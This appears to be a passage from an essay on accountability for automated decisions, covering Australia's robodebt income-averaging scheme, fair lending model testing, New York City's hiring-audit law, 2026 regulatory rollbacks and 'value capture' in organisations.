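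Ignorance doesn't explain every case. In Australia's robodebt scheme, officials knew about the central fault before the scheme began.

### Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how the scheme started and why it lasted more than four years. Australian law based most benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, but employers reported pay to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system treated the difference as an overpayment.

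Suppose Dan earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job and honestly claims $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. His employer's record shows only that it paid him $26,000 that year, so the system divides the total evenly and treats him as having earned $1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, the system calculates that Dan was overpaid $400 in each of the 13 fortnights he claimed. He owes nothing, but he gets a demand for $5,200, perhaps with a 10 percent penalty.

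Before robodebt, the human services department, which ran the payments, had rarely used averaging, and usually when the recipient agreed that their pay had been regular. Its staff had also examined files and asked employers for details. Under robodebt, recipients had to go online and disprove the averaged figure themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. People who didn't respond, or couldn't explain the discrepancy, got a debt.

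*Summary of the report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) describes a long series of warnings. Several came from the social services department, which was responsible for the law on benefits.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The human services department's own analysis found that over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from debts calculated by hand | Officials pressed on with the proposal |
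| 2014 to January 2015 | The social services department advised that averaging did not fit the law | Human services officials removed the word "averaging" from the proposal but kept the method |
| Mid-2015 | About 60 percent of people in a pilot did not respond, so averaging would decide their debts | A draft briefing for the head of the department went no further |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported that the process missed information needed to calculate debts | The head of the department did not engage with her concerns |
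| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | The department neither appealed nor stopped |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm sent unfavourable draft advice | The social services department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |

The main reason for ignoring the warnings was money. Ministers wanted to save money on welfare, and the government had budgeted for 4.77 billion Australian dollars in savings from the scheme. Managers judged it by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. A false debt presumably counted towards both as much as a real one did, so errors could make the scheme look more successful.

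Even the public argument about accuracy used the wrong measure. The department said that about 80 percent of the people it first wrote to in late 2016 turned out to have a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent the error rate. But the department had calculated many of those debts by averaging, so neither figure measured how many were real.

Officials also hid the problem from people who could have stopped the scheme. The submission to Cabinet in March 2015 said there would be no change to how the department assessed income. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, social services officials withheld the 2014 legal advice and then gave a false account of it. The Ombudsman's report relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments later cited that report in their defence. The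 Commission had to infer many of the motives, and several of the officials disputed its account, but the documents are clearer about what the departments had been told.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised on the scheme's legality, and closed the scheme in June 2020. It refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.75 billion in debts. The scheme had saved about 406 million dollars and cost 971 million, a net loss of 565 million. Two mothers told the Commission that their sons had died by suicide after being caught up in it, and the Commission was confident there had been other such deaths.

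Robodebt needed no machine learning. A spreadsheet could have done the calculation, and the lawyers who objected in 2014 understood the fault from a description of the method. The Commission recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider giving some body the power to audit those decisions. The audit proposal is probably the more important, because welfare groups were publicly describing the scheme's faults by early 2017 and the department still continued it for almost three more years.

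### What makes lenders test their models

US bank examiners have long been able to inspect lenders for discrimination even when no one has complained. Employment law, by contrast, depends almost entirely on complaints, and it is hard for applicants to complain if they never learn why an employer rejected them.

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. Everyone they spoke to at a lender covered by the law described a unit responsible for preventing discrimination, and nearly all believed they had to test their models. They worried more about examinations than about lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". An interviewee who knew the insurance industry, where regulators didn't require such tests, had not seen companies run them regularly.

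Fear of examiners also limited the work. Some lenders tested only for disparities by race and sex because that seemed to satisfy regulators, though the law covers other characteristics too. Others put their effort into documents that justified a disparity. One lawyer's firm often didn't run statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change.

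When a test does find a disparity, the fair lending team can only advise the executives, who decide what to do. Suppose a fairer model would reduce a bank's profit by $2 million, and a finding of discrimination would cost it $20 million. If the executives think there is a 5 percent chance of such a finding, the expected cost is $1 million, and they keep the old model. At 15 percent, the expected cost is $3 million, and they switch, even though the disparity is the same.

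In practice, many firms would accept almost no loss of accuracy to reduce a disparity. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it, yet refuse a loss of that size when it would reduce a disparity.

Lenders' caution about the law also made it harder to fix their models. Many kept data on race away from the people who built the models, in case using it counted as discrimination in itself. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but weren't allowed to see the analysis that showed what was wrong with it.

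The most common remedy was to remove one input at a time and retrain. This often fails with complex models, since several inputs can carry the same information. If a model can infer an applicant's neighbourhood from both a postcode and a bank branch, removing only one changes little. A few lenders instead trained thousands of versions and picked the fairest of those whose performance was within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

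The sample included no small lenders or state regulators, and people tend to describe their own work favourably. Typical practice may therefore be worse than these accounts suggest.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly audits of automated hiring tools. It relies on publication instead of examiners, so employers must post the results and tell candidates about the tool. In 2024 research cited by Galdón-Clavell, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 5 percent had posted an audit. Of the audits they found, 96 percent reported passing impact ratios.

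That 96 percent is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because the law sets no minimum ratio and an employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and half the tools fail the four-fifths rule. If 24 employers publish passing audits and one publishes a failing audit, 96 percent of the published audits will pass. A published pass can also hide failures in particular jobs, as the pymetrics averages did. But a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer may not use a tool that the law covers.

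The city's enforcement agency was poorly equipped to detect violations. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, where the agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants in those cases often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain.

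Examiners are probably one reason testing is routine in lending and rare, or at least rarely visible, in New York hiring. But lenders have also had about fifty years to get used to their law, whereas New York's hiring law, Local Law 144, took effect in 2023.

### When the law changes its mind

Outsiders can hold an institution to a legal standard even if the institution's own promises are vague. In 2026 several governments weakened or postponed their standards.

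A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, removed disparate impact from the US credit regulation. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, including deliberately using a neutral criterion as a proxy for race or sex (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*).

The CFPB argued that the regulation had to match the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and that this outweighed people's reliance on the old reading. The consumer law organisation NCLC's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that the wording supports the old reading. The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, and NCLC says the Supreme Court was interpreting the same language when it recognised disparate impact in *Griggs*. The Court has since said that a discrimination law can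 cover unequal effects if its wording concerns the consequences of an action as well as the intent behind it. The dispute is largely about whether this act's wording covers consequences.

The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court in Washington, arguing that the rule conflicts with the act, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately, and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's model, is one of the firms representing the Alliance. The suit did not seek to suspend the rule while the court considers the case.

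Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. For personal loans, car loans and credit cards, whether lenders face such claims now depends more on state law and on whether courts accept the CFPB's reading.

The change in supervision may matter more than the change in the rule. Before amending the regulation, the CFPB said in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. Cooley notes that another federal bank regulator removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations. If lenders tested their models mainly because of examinations, these decisions lower the expected cost of leaving a disparity alone, much like the fall from 15 to 5 percent in the example above. Black and colleagues finished their interviews too early to show whether lenders have cut back on testing. One lawyer they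 interviewed warned that testing without a legal mandate can add to a firm's legal risk, presumably because the results could be used against it.

Colorado's replacement law dropped the regular assessments that its 2024 law had required. The European Union has kept its rules but postponed them. Its AI Act treats AI systems used in employment as high-risk and requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release. Galdón-Clavell reports that a package agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The delay gives companies more time to prepare but makes job applicants wait longer for these protections.

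### Changing the values to fit the tool

An institution can also close a gap by lowering its own standard. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when people with rich and subtle values adopt a simplified version of them, usually a number, and let it dominate their decisions. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring mostly about steps.

In *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, Bate and Lloyd (2026) argue that generative AI can gradually change an organisation's principles because it writes the summaries and justifications with which the organisation explains itself. They imagine a small business that uses it to answer customers. Good service might once have meant a considered reply, but over time it comes to mean an instant one, without anyone deciding to lower the standard or breaking a rule. Bate and Lloyd suggest that organisations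 regularly review decisions made with AI in areas such as hiring, and ask whether the meaning of fairness or care has changed.

This is an opinion article with no measurements, and Nguyen's argument is philosophical. The closest thing to an observation is probably Passi and Barocas's study, which followed one team on a car-finance project over a few months. The team began by asking who was a good lead and ended by asking whose credit score was above 500.

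A proper test of this idea would need dated records of what institutions said they valued before they adopted a tool and some years afterwards, and the same records from similar institutions that didn't adopt one. Some of the changes they showed would still be sensible. An employer that stops asking for "polish" because nobody could define it hasn't necessarily changed its values to fit its software. But if an employer redefines merit as a high score on its hiring test, an audit against the new definition will find no gap, even though the employer still rejects the same people.
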